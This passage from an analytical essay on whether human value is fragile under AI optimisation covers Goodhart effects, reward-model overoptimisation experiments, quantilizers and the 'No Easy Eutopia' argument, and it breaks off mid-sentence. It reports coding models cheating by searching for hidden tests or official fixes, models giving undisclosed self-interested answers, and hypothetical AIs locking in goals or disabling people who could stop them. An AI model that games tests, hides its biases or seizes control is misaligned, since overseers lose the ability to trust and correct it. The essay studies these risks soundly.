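Complexity doesn't imply fragility, though. A face is complex, but a slightly wrong face is still a face. Simple things can also be fragile, like a six-digit PIN that fails if a single digit is wrong. Nor is complexity enough to make a future valuable. Soares illustrates this in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* with a parable about an AI that fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that nobody watches. The shows are complex in the technical sense because no two of the puppets' utterances are alike.

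#### Is any part individually necessary?

This premise is much more controversial. If the replayed experience is blissful, Yudkowsky has to say that endless bliss is hardly better than extinction. Anyone who would rather have the bliss for certain than a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction values the bliss at more than 0.1, and so disagrees with him.

The answer depends on how much a repeated experience is worth. Suppose a future has room for N experiences, and that in a varied future each is worth 1 on average. An AI without boredom picks the best possible experience, worth b, and plays it N times. Each repeat is worth a fraction r of the first playing. The share of the varied future's value that survives is:

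(b + (N − 1) × r × b) / N

When N is very large, the fraction of value that survives is approximately r × b. If repeats are worth nothing (r = 0), almost everything is lost. If a repeat is worth a tenth of the original (r = 0.1) and the best experience is twice as good as the average one (b = 2), about a fifth survives. If repeats count in full (r = 1), the replayed future is better than the varied one.

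A classical utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of happiness, would give full value to every repeat of a happy experience. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write *Claude's Constitution*, mentions in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that some of his friends endorse futures of endlessly repeated optimal experiences, or of wonderful experiences with no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would destroy all value if they brought about the futures they endorse.

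The example of missing consciousness is harder to reject, because people who care only about experiences would see no value in a future without it. Carlsmith knows a few people who tie moral importance less closely to consciousness, but he describes this as more of a fringe view. So most people would probably accept that at least one part of value is necessary, even if they disagree about boredom and contact with reality, and the argument needs only one such part if it is the one the AI lacks.

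#### Would the AI lack such a part?

The more necessary parts there are, the more likely the AI is to miss one. If there are 20 and the AI has a 95% chance of learning each, its chance of learning all of them is 36%. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, which seems doubtful, since a training method good enough to teach 19 of the parts would probably teach the twentieth too.

The AI doesn't have to lack a value completely for most of the future's value to be lost. In MIRI's version of the boredom case, an alien species has almost all of our values but gets bored much less easily. It devotes most of its computing power to replaying one peak experience over and over with slightly different pixel colours, which the aliens might consider enough variety.

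#### Does the AI steer strongly, and could anything restore the missing part?

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that always takes whichever action most advances its goal. A less relentless AI might stop long before it had eliminated everything its goal ignores, so the amount of value lost depends heavily on how hard the AI pursues that goal.

A value left out of an AI's goals might also reappear because it is useful. Boredom looks like a good candidate, since a mind that never tries anything new won't find out what works best. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient mind explores only as much as it needs to, then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. Someone with 10,000 dinners ahead, who cared only about the food, might try each of 50 restaurants four times and then eat the remaining 9,800 dinners at the best one. Most of us would get sick of eating there, but Yudkowsky thinks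 our desire for continual novelty is a quirk of human evolution that most possible minds wouldn't share.

The AI would have no reason to correct the mistake, because it would judge any change to its goal by the goal it already has, and by that standard nothing is missing. Humans would object to losing their desire for novelty partly because they have that desire. Yudkowsky writes that once it is gone, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back".

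Something could still be common even if nobody is aiming at it, so the argument needs another step. The usual one is that a good future takes resources, and most goals are better served by using those resources for something else. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

The resource argument works well for an AI that wants paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. It works less well for an AI with nearly the right goal, because that AI isn't indifferent to us. The mind without boredom still wants good experiences, so it has to make something capable of having them. The argument shows that this mind won't use any resources on variety, but to conclude that what it makes instead is worthless, we also need the premise that variety is necessary.

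### Fragile values and diverging minds

In all these examples, something is missing or nearly missing. People often draw a broader lesson from them, which Carlsmith sums up as the idea that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong goal tends to lead to valueless or horrible places. His more careful definition of value fragility compares two agents, A and B, whose values would still differ slightly after each had reflected on them. If value is fragile, we should by default expect a future optimised very intensely for A's values to be worth little by B's.

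Some pairs of values are clearly not fragile in this sense. If A wants at least one paperclip to exist and B wants as many as possible, B's ideal universe satisfies A completely, although A's ideal universe might greatly disappoint B. People who care only about preventing suffering would also have little objection to a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer.

Value fragility is different from the claim that two agents with slightly different desires and convictions would end up with different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of minds might settle on exactly the same values, even though anything slightly different from those values would lead to a terrible future. Or similar minds might settle on different values and still be quite pleased with each other's futures. We should expect to find our neighbours' ideal futures nearly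 worthless only if both claims are true.

If many starting points lead to the same values, AI developers could make small mistakes in an AI's initial character without much harm, as long as the AI then reflected in the right way. An error that survived reflection would still be as damaging as the fragility of value implies.

Carlsmith writes that the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for value fragility is a version of Goodhart's law. Two agents, A and B, may have goals that agree across a limited range of situations. But a powerful optimiser pursuing A's goal searches a far larger range, where the two goals no longer agree, so the future that scores highest on A's goal is no more likely than any other to score well on B's. B should then expect that future to be about as valuable as a random arrangement of matter, which most of us would value very little.

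Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight. It assumes the agreement breaks down completely, and he thinks we'd need to say a lot more about when and why that happens. If some agreement remained even among extreme futures, B could expect a better result than a random arrangement would give.

### The same argument between humans

The Goodhart argument isn't specific to machines, and in *An even deeper atheism* Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't also apply between humans. Classical utilitarians have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, and each might find the other's version nearly worthless. Ordinary selfishness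 also makes people's values differ, because each person wants good things for themselves.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a stretch of track, and a passenger traveling only within that stretch can take any of them, but they end on opposite sides of the map. Most moral systems likewise agree that we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor, because people developed them to fit familiar cases like those.

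If we followed this reasoning to its conclusion, each of us would have to conclude that only our own values could produce a good future, and that even ours would no longer do so once we fell in love or read a book that changed us. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that if every additional powerful being with different values made our situation worse, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, and takes this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. This is a fair objection to the idea that different values are always a threat. It has less force against the original argument, which is about a single agent that decides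 the whole future, because population growth has never produced a person with that much power.

I wouldn't call any of this a refutation. The conclusion that most human-run futures would be nearly worthless by our own standards is unwelcome but not contradictory. MacAskill already accepts something similar, since he expects a surviving humanity to achieve less than a tenth of the best feasible value. But we can't assume, without some reason, that slight differences in values are ruinous between humans and AI systems and harmless between humans.

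The obvious reason would be that humans would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong, convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. In 2013, MIRI relied on a related hope that if two teams each built an AI that worked out what people would want on reflection, the results would be about equally good even if one team was 20% kinder.

The comparison with humans broadens the argument but makes it a weaker reason to fear AI in particular. If human-run futures would be nearly worthless too, we lose little by having a nearly-right AI in control instead of humans. To show that we would lose a lot, we need to show that the differences between human and AI values would forfeit most of the future's value, while the differences among humans would forfeit much less.

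Carlsmith suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining any agent as dictator of the universe. Humans have never all shared the same goals, and we manage to live together partly because no one has had the power to impose their goals on everyone else.

### Would a learned copy leave anything out?

In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace compares learned values with learned faces. The comparison is mostly an objection to the premise that the AI's goal would lack something necessary. She adds that even a written description of value might come quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

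The comparison with faces drew a long series of replies. One was that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Machine learning has proved very good at modelling complicated things, including human values, but an AI with a good model of our values could still pursue other goals. Grace's comparison therefore helps only if developers can make the AI pursue the values it has learned to recognise.

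Other replies concerned the gap between a typical face and the highest-scoring one. One commenter proposed testing how much this gap matters by finding the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like and seeing whether it looks like a cat to us. In similar experiments, researchers who adjust an image to make a network's neurons respond as strongly as possible, without other constraints, get noise and nonsensical patterns.

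That is evidence against trusting a learned goal under heavy optimisation, though it comes from networks trained only on images. Another commenter predicted that a system trained on much richer data, including touch, sound and interaction with the world, would form nearly the same concept of a tree as we do. The leading sceptic accepted this for trees but not for values. Two outcomes that seem almost the same to an AI might be disastrously different to us, and since we can't say exactly what our values are, we couldn't check.

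The commenter who defended learned concepts also conceded that if we froze an AI's idea of human values and then increased its capabilities, the result would be reasonably likely to be bad, though perhaps not. He was more hopeful because he expected the AI to keep learning. That reason for hope no longer applies if the AI's goals are permanently frozen.

Grace also relies on correction, but before the goal becomes permanent. She points out that corporations, political processes and many other things in the world already don't quite share our values, and that laws and social pressure keep correcting them. If AI systems gain influence slowly enough, people may be able to correct them in the same way. The outcome would then depend on how fast AI influence grows compared with how fast we can fix the errors. By the time the remaining errors become permanent, she thinks, we might recognise the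 result as a "wondrous utopia, just not the very best".

A wondrous future can still have a very low value on the scale, so Grace could be right about what the future would be like to live in even if it had lost almost everything. But Yudkowsky is making a stronger claim, since his boredom case is supposed to be a future that nobody would call wondrous.

### Fragile under which process?

A later review of Grace's post argued that both sides had left out what happens between an agent's motives and the outcome. Fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when those motives change slightly, and this depends on the system acting on them. A flawed goal may lead to a terrible result if an AI maximises it without limit, but things might turn out fine if the same goal is given to a quantilizer, or to an AI that asks permission before doing anything irreversible. Two people could therefore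 agree on how flawed the goal is and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because they are imagining different AI systems.

The reviewer read Yudkowsky's original claim as being about whatever steers the future, whether an AI or humanity itself. Something has to push events towards what we value, because no course of action serves every goal at once. The reviewer had proved a result of this kind for a standard model of decision-making. An agent that has to commit to a plan with no idea which goal is the true one can't guarantee losing less than half of the achievable value.

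One of the commenters on the review still wanted to study the goal separately from the process, and sketched a simple model in which value near the best possible world falls steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, let value be 1 − 50x² − 0.01y², where x and y measure how far the world is from the best one in two respects. An error of 0.1 in x removes half of the value, while the same error in y removes a ten-thousandth. If the laws of physics or the structure of society prevent x from moving, even an AI with quite a bad goal can do little harm.

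The commenter admitted that the model has many problems. One is that it describes only small departures from the best world, while a powerful AI might move the world very far from it. But the model does show why "slightly wrong" is too vague to tell us how much value would be lost. We need to know the direction of the error and whether the AI can move the world in that direction.

We also need to know how large the error is, and, as Carlsmith has argued, paperclips are a poor guide to that. An AI that wants paperclips has values that are very wrong, and even a half-hearted effort to make paperclips would produce almost nothing that people care about. A better example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. In familiar situations it would do nearly the same things as an AI that understood them perfectly. The two might behave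 very differently only if the first pursued its odd ideas very hard, in situations unlike any it had met before.

Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws in an AI system's motives could be a serious problem if the system optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), that we don't need to build systems like that.

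## How the loss depends on how hard the goal is pursued

Carlsmith's reply helps only if a flawed goal does less damage when an AI pursues it less hard. The usual reason for expecting this is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure that tracks a goal stops doing so when somebody pushes hard on the measure itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from chatbots. Among the answers a chatbot normally gives, the longer ones may tend to be better, so a system trained on those answers may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. A search for the highest-scoring answer may then find one that is enormously long and no better for it.

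This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which measures that agree in ordinary cases diverge at the extremes. The argument for value fragility that Carlsmith discusses relies on it.

### Choosing the best of many plans

Suppose an AI looks at n plans and carries out the one that scores highest on its proxy. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's proxy score is its true value plus an error that is independent of that value.

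How much the AI achieves depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. They might also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Such errors are light-tailed, which means that very large ones are extremely rare. Alternatively, the proxy might be exactly right about 999 plans in every 1,000 and overrate the remaining one by at least 10, with half of these errors exceeding 20, a tenth exceeding 100 and a hundredth exceeding 1,000. These errors are heavy-tailed, because the chance of an error falls slowly as its size grows. The table gives the average true value of the chosen plan.

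| Plans considered | Best plan available | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.02 |

With light-tailed errors, the AI gets about 71% of the best available value however many plans it considers. Half of the winning plan's score is real value and the rest is error, so searching more plans keeps increasing the value the AI achieves.

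The heavy-tailed proxy is accurate far more often, and it gives better results when the AI chooses among up to 100 plans. But 10,000 plans will include about ten whose scores are too high, and the AI will choose one of those. The chosen plan typically scores around 140, but its true value is no higher than a random plan's. The AI would have done much better if it had considered only 100 plans.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results, assuming that the errors are independent of true value. If the errors have much heavier tails than true value does, demanding ever higher scores brings expected true value back to its starting level. If the errors are light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit.

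In this model, catastrophe means only doing no better than chance, which is harmless when choosing among a chatbot's ordinary answers but much worse when choosing among all the ways to arrange a galaxy's matter.

Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails don't guarantee much without it. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only plans of middling quality have any error in their scores. An AI that accepts only very high scores then ends up with middling plans, because error never raises the scores of the excellent ones.

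### Experiments with language models

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed a true standard that was easy to consult. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, a network trained to predict which answer people would prefer, and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements. Then they optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

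The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. When the method was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy liked best, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it began. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

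By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, the score would return to its starting level at the best of about five million. Beyond that, the formula has the score falling without limit. When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the curve had a slightly different shape but also rose and then fell.

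Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because normally distributed random error in the proxy would only have slowed the rise. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which means the true score fell less under strong optimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

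Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Their theorem would then predict no fall in quality, so they suspect the errors in such models aren't independent of quality. Answers a reward model badly overrates may tend to be bad.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

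In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much extra data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then let each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

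This is very slow growth. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, doubling the gain achievable with a proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also derive the same relationship from a theoretical model in which the values of answers follow a bell curve. They conclude that the amount of optimisation we allow should grow only with the logarithm of the data, since going further risks over-optimising.

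Reward models still have obvious weak spots. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with up to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 68% to 84%. On one type of exploit, one model chose correctly only 21% of the time. The largest model did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories.

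### Current models under pressure

Those experiments use artificial gold standards, but models also exploit the rewards that companies use in training. Developers often reward coding models for passing a set of tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for answers, by searching the project's history for the official fix or the file system for hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, which suggests that models cheat more when honest work is unlikely to earn the reward. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers.

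Training by reward may make models exploit loopholes more often. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. It cautions that this is a single comparison within one model family, and that such rates depend heavily on the tasks.

Cheating on tests is evidence of a model's habits more than its values, and *Value Leakage* (2026) addresses values more directly. When users mentioned a possible investment and asked for the probability that the AI bubble would burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in OpenAI. The models didn't acknowledge this influence in their answers or written reasoning. The paper doesn't claim that models pursue these values robustly in other settings, so we can't infer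 what they would do with a great deal of power.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) made models choose between two competing values and then put the models under pressure. Their choices tended to shift from pleasure and exploration towards security and achieving goals. Pleasure and exploration are close to what Yudkowsky worries about losing, and it would be a bad sign if powerful systems also dropped them first. But this is weak evidence about a permanent future, because the test used isolated either-or choices and, as the paper acknowledges, a model can be induced to act on a value it doesn't endorse.

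### From chatbots to a civilisation

Choosing the best of 60,000 answers is about as selective as making 16 yes-or-no choices in a row. An AI deciding what to do with a solar system could be vastly more selective, and its options would differ from one another far more than a chatbot's answers do. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their results, partly because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They also note that a gold model doesn't capture any gap between what people's labels reward and what people want.

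We also can't convert these results into the value of a future. A gold score that falls by one standard deviation means a somewhat worse answer, but the experiments don't show what fraction of a best feasible future that would correspond to.

Some evidence is encouraging. Larger proxies and more data both helped, and a very capable AI would presumably understand human values much better than a model with 3 billion parameters. So the loss depends on whether the AI's goal improves as fast as its power to pursue it. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the proxy k times would add βd log(k) to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same. After lock-in, this retraining stops, but the AI's power can keep growing.

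In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to work out mathematically what happens when the AI is extremely capable. They compare two ways of acting without any guidance from the designer. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues a random goal might rearrange the whole world beyond recognition. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between these two outcomes.

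They prove that a fully capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its goal contains at least D/a bits of information about the true goal. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and a is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the most achievable outcome if it tried.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, random goals achieve about 0.001, and a is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the goal needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitively large, because an outcome is an entire history of events. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case most turned out to be unachievable.

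The least plausible assumption is that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. Human values have much more structure, and someone who learns that a plague in Paris would be bad doesn't need to be told separately about Lyon. A second theorem covers an agent that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work, so the result is a reason to worry about goals learned case by case, but it doesn't show that every learned goal would fail.

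They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If developers can supply any information at all, some proxy does better than unguided behaviour when the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. This requires that some unguided policies are better than others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the improvement is large.

### Ways of optimising less

The best-known of the limited designs that Cross and colleagues favour is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI. It works as follows:

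1. Start with a base distribution over possible actions, for instance one that gives each action the probability that a human would take it.
2. Rank the actions by how well the AI expects them to serve its goal.
3. Keep only the top fraction q of the distribution, such as the top 10%.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, this puts a limit on the expected cost of side effects that the AI's goal ignores. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and is never negative, then:

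expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

Picking from the top 10% of actions does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as picking from the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves the AI's goal better.

The heavy-tailed proxy overrates one plan in 1,000. An AI that picks from the top 10% of plans chooses an overrated one 1% of the time, and the average true value of its choices is about 1.74. Picking from the top 1% raises the average to about 2.43, but 10% of the choices are overrated. The top 0.1% contains only overrated plans, so the average drops to 0. The best q therefore depends on how common the errors are, which developers may not know. If an overrated plan could end civilisation, choosing one even 1% of the time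 would be far too often.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the base distribution. If only harmful actions score well on the proxy, a quantilizer will choose harmful actions. For tasks like driving and programming, the base distribution can draw on records of what people do. It is unclear what it should be for decisions no human has ever made, such as how to settle galaxies.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee can fail when hidden effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad. The base distribution might look safe on average only because a few actions do enormous unnoticed good, and a quantilizer could discard those actions and keep the harmful ones. In that case, only imitating the base distribution exactly is sure to be safe. The forum post *when to use quantilization* argues that this is the right model for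 a fully general, autonomous AI, because its actions could have complex effects on everything that comes later.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using people's recorded play as the base distribution. In one, the true aim was to make a hopping robot travel forwards, but the reward was for leaning forwards. A system that maximised the reward leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games, but they were clearly better than plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, and only when they drew on the top 1% of play. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

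For an AI with permanent control, the most serious problem may be repetition. If it picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten successive decisions, a particular sequence of actions can be 10 billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A civilisation's AI would make far more than ten decisions, so its behaviour could become extreme even if each choice were mild. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to whole sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it requires an assumption about how costs at different times are related.

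Another approach is satisficing, in which an AI accepts any action that meets its goal well enough. The standard objection is that building a second AI that maximises is a very effective way to get a good-enough result. A quantilizer is less likely to do this, provided that building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. A satisficer may also take extreme actions to make sure it meets a modest target. For example, an AI with the goal of making only a few trillion paperclips might still disable anyone who could stop it.

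Developers limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or by ending training early. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better result for a given distance from the original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, such a penalty may not help at all. A model can behave normally nearly all the time and very rarely do something that gets an enormous score, which can raise its average score without limit while hardly changing its measured distance.

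### Would an AI in permanent control hold back?

An AI that controlled everything would have no rivals to limit it and as much time as it wanted. Yudkowsky and others tend to assume that it would optimise as hard as its intelligence allowed. Carlsmith isn't so sure, and points out that the picture of an AI filling the universe with paperclips depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss.

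One assumption is that the AI's goal is linear in resources, so a second galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. An AI could instead get 99% of what it wants from a single solar system. Carlsmith thinks this would greatly affect whether it tries to seize power, because it would have little to gain. It matters less once the AI has permanent control. If taking the remaining galaxies takes little effort and nothing in its goal counts against it, the AI has reason to take them for the last 1%. For the same reason, an AI with many desires may use most of its resources on whichever one is hardest to satisfy.

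The paperclip picture also assumes that the AI cares about all future times equally. An AI that cared only about the next century would have no reason to shape the distant future. But such an AI would have less reason to make its goals permanent, so AI systems that lock in their own goals may be unusually concerned with the long term. This doesn't apply if people make an AI's goals permanent.

Another assumption is that the AI has just one desire. An AI with many desires, some of them shared with us, is safer than a paperclip maximiser in one respect, because it has some reason to make things we value. But Carlsmith notes that it might still make very little of them if satisfying its other desires were a better use of resources.

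Finally, a paperclip maximiser cares only about outcomes. People also have rules about how they may act, such as not lying or killing. An AI could have such rules too, and they would exclude many extreme plans from the start. This may be the most useful of the four differences while an AI is gaining power. It helps less afterwards, because an AI could follow every rule we gave it and still fill an empty galaxy with something worthless.

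Carlsmith also doubts that every sophisticated agent must end up maximising some quantity. If he is right, an AI's intelligence doesn't determine how hard it will optimise, and we might be able to choose that separately. But nobody has yet shown how to build a superintelligence that reliably limits how hard it optimises, least of all over billions of years.

### What mildness costs

Even if we could build a mild AI, we might not want it to run the future. Carlsmith raises this worry himself, asking whether "less optimised" just means "worse". MIRI accepts that an AI that avoids extraordinary strategies gives up some of the benefits of superintelligence along with the risks.

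Suppose an AI has exactly the right goal but pursues it mildly, picking at random from the best 1% of the ordinary range of ways the future could go. A best feasible future, worth 1, is at about the 99.99th percentile, so only about one pick in a hundred would be that good or better. If the other futures in the top 1% are worth 0.9 on average, the expected value is about 0.90, and mildness loses a tenth of what was possible. If they are worth 0.05 on average, the expected value is about 0.06, and mildness loses 94%.

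The alternative is an AI that maximises a nearly-right goal and brings about either a best feasible future or one worth nothing. When the rest of the top 1% is worth 0.9, the maximiser is better only if its chance of success is above 90%. When the rest is worth 0.05, a 6% chance is enough.

The case for mildness looks stronger if we measure the loss against what humans would achieve. A quantilizer that works from ordinary human conduct should do a little better than humans as long as its goal is roughly right and its hidden harms are small. But if MacAskill is right that humanity should expect to achieve little of the possible value even if it survives, such an AI could do as well as humans would and still forgo nearly all of that value. Whether it would forgo that much depends on how rare the best futures are and how much better they are than the merely good ones.

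## The argument that very good futures are a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, August 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that the best futures are rare and that most others fall far short of them. They consider futures in which humanity survives and becomes very rich, people get most of what they want, and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best possible outcome. They think very few of these futures would be mostly-great. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, theirs doesn't depend on a powerful optimiser with the wrong goal.

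MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that very good futures are a narrow target, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best. Roughly, a view is fussy if it rates fewer than 1% of the futures being considered as mostly-great. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of their essay, MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) (2025) accept that an easygoing view of common-sense utopia is intuitive, but they think the intuition is mistaken.

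### Flaws that nobody would complain about

Moorhouse and MacAskill first point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and that often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. They think the present is also seriously flawed, because the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. An environmentalist would point instead to the loss of species, a socialist to inequality, and a religious conservative to the decline of faith and marriage. These critics disagree about what has gone wrong, but each thinks a serious flaw can persist while most people carry on happily.

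Wealth might cure some of these flaws. An easygoing liberal could say that a good future is one where people can live as they like, so abundance and freedom are nearly enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with a list of mistakes that could remain even in common-sense utopia:

- If what matters is the total amount of wellbeing, a society that stays small loses nearly everything it could have had, but if only wellbeing above some threshold counts, a huge population of mildly happy people could be the mistake.
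- If people own digital minds as they own software today, those minds could vastly outnumber humans and live much worse lives than they might have had.
- If a society has the wrong theory of wellbeing, it could fill the future with blissful minds that never learn or achieve anything, or with rich and striving lives when bliss was all that mattered.
- If whoever reaches other star systems first can keep them, a handful of people could end up with nearly all the matter there is and squander it.
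- If a society finds the best kind of life and copies it everywhere, it loses nearly all value on views that care about variety.

They add eight more, including the weight a society gives to suffering, the pleasures it bans and how much it discounts the future. With discounting, a mistake that is easy to miss can lose a lot of value. Suppose that in 2100 a society starts to value each year 2% less than the year before. It would accept losing half a unit of value in every year from 2300 onwards to gain one extra unit in 2101. Over a million years, it would lose nearly half a million units.

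Most of these issues have no option that is acceptable on every reasonable moral view. For example, leaving distant galaxies untouched as nature reserves would please some environmentalists, but people who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would say it wastes nearly all the potential value.

Forethought compares our sense that such futures are almost good enough to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to think one more thing would make life nearly perfect, then to want something else once we have it. If we reached common-sense utopia and got used to it, we might see how much better things could be. But the comparison could also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who recovers from a painful illness and soon starts complaining about the neighbours may have been right, while ill, about how good a healthy life would be.

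### Two of the flaws in a nearly-right AI

The list is about human societies, but an AI could make the same mistakes, and two of them seem especially likely to get through training.

One is the theory of wellbeing, of which philosophers have three main accounts. Hedonism counts only conscious experiences, objective list theories add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference-satisfaction theories count getting what one wants. Like the train lines in Scott Alexander's analogy, these accounts run together at first and diverge later. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that they give similar advice today, because money, health and education usually help people on all three.

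Suppose developers train an AI on millions of human judgements about how to help people. Whichever theory of wellbeing the AI learns, it will agree with nearly all of the judgements, so the developers have little chance of noticing if it learns the wrong one. The theories have very different implications once the AI can design new kinds of minds. A hedonist AI might then fill the galaxies with machines that feel bliss and do nothing else. On an objective list theory, that future could lose almost all of its potential value, although the AI never gave a bad answer in training.

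The other is the treatment of digital minds. Suppose an AI cares deeply about people but sees digital minds as tools. It looks after 100 billion people, whose lives are worth 1 each, and runs 100 trillion digital workers, whose lives are worth 0.05 each but could have been worth 1. If we add up the value of all these lives, this future achieves about 5% of what it could have, even though all the humans in it may be delighted.

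Developers might even teach this mistake on purpose. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill predicts that AI companies will train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. The opposite mistake is also risky, because digital minds with full voting rights could soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

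### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a simple model of how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Give the future a score between 0 and 1 on each of N issues, and let its value be the product of the scores:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

One of their examples has six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

Suppose that each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the scores are independent. The average score is 0.5 however many issues there are, but the average product for N issues is 1/2^N. With five issues, the average product is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48.

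These are raw products, so we have to divide them by the value of a best feasible future before we can compare them with the scale. If we take the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do in this example, a mostly-great future needs a product of at least 0.24. For five issues, the chance of a product below t is:

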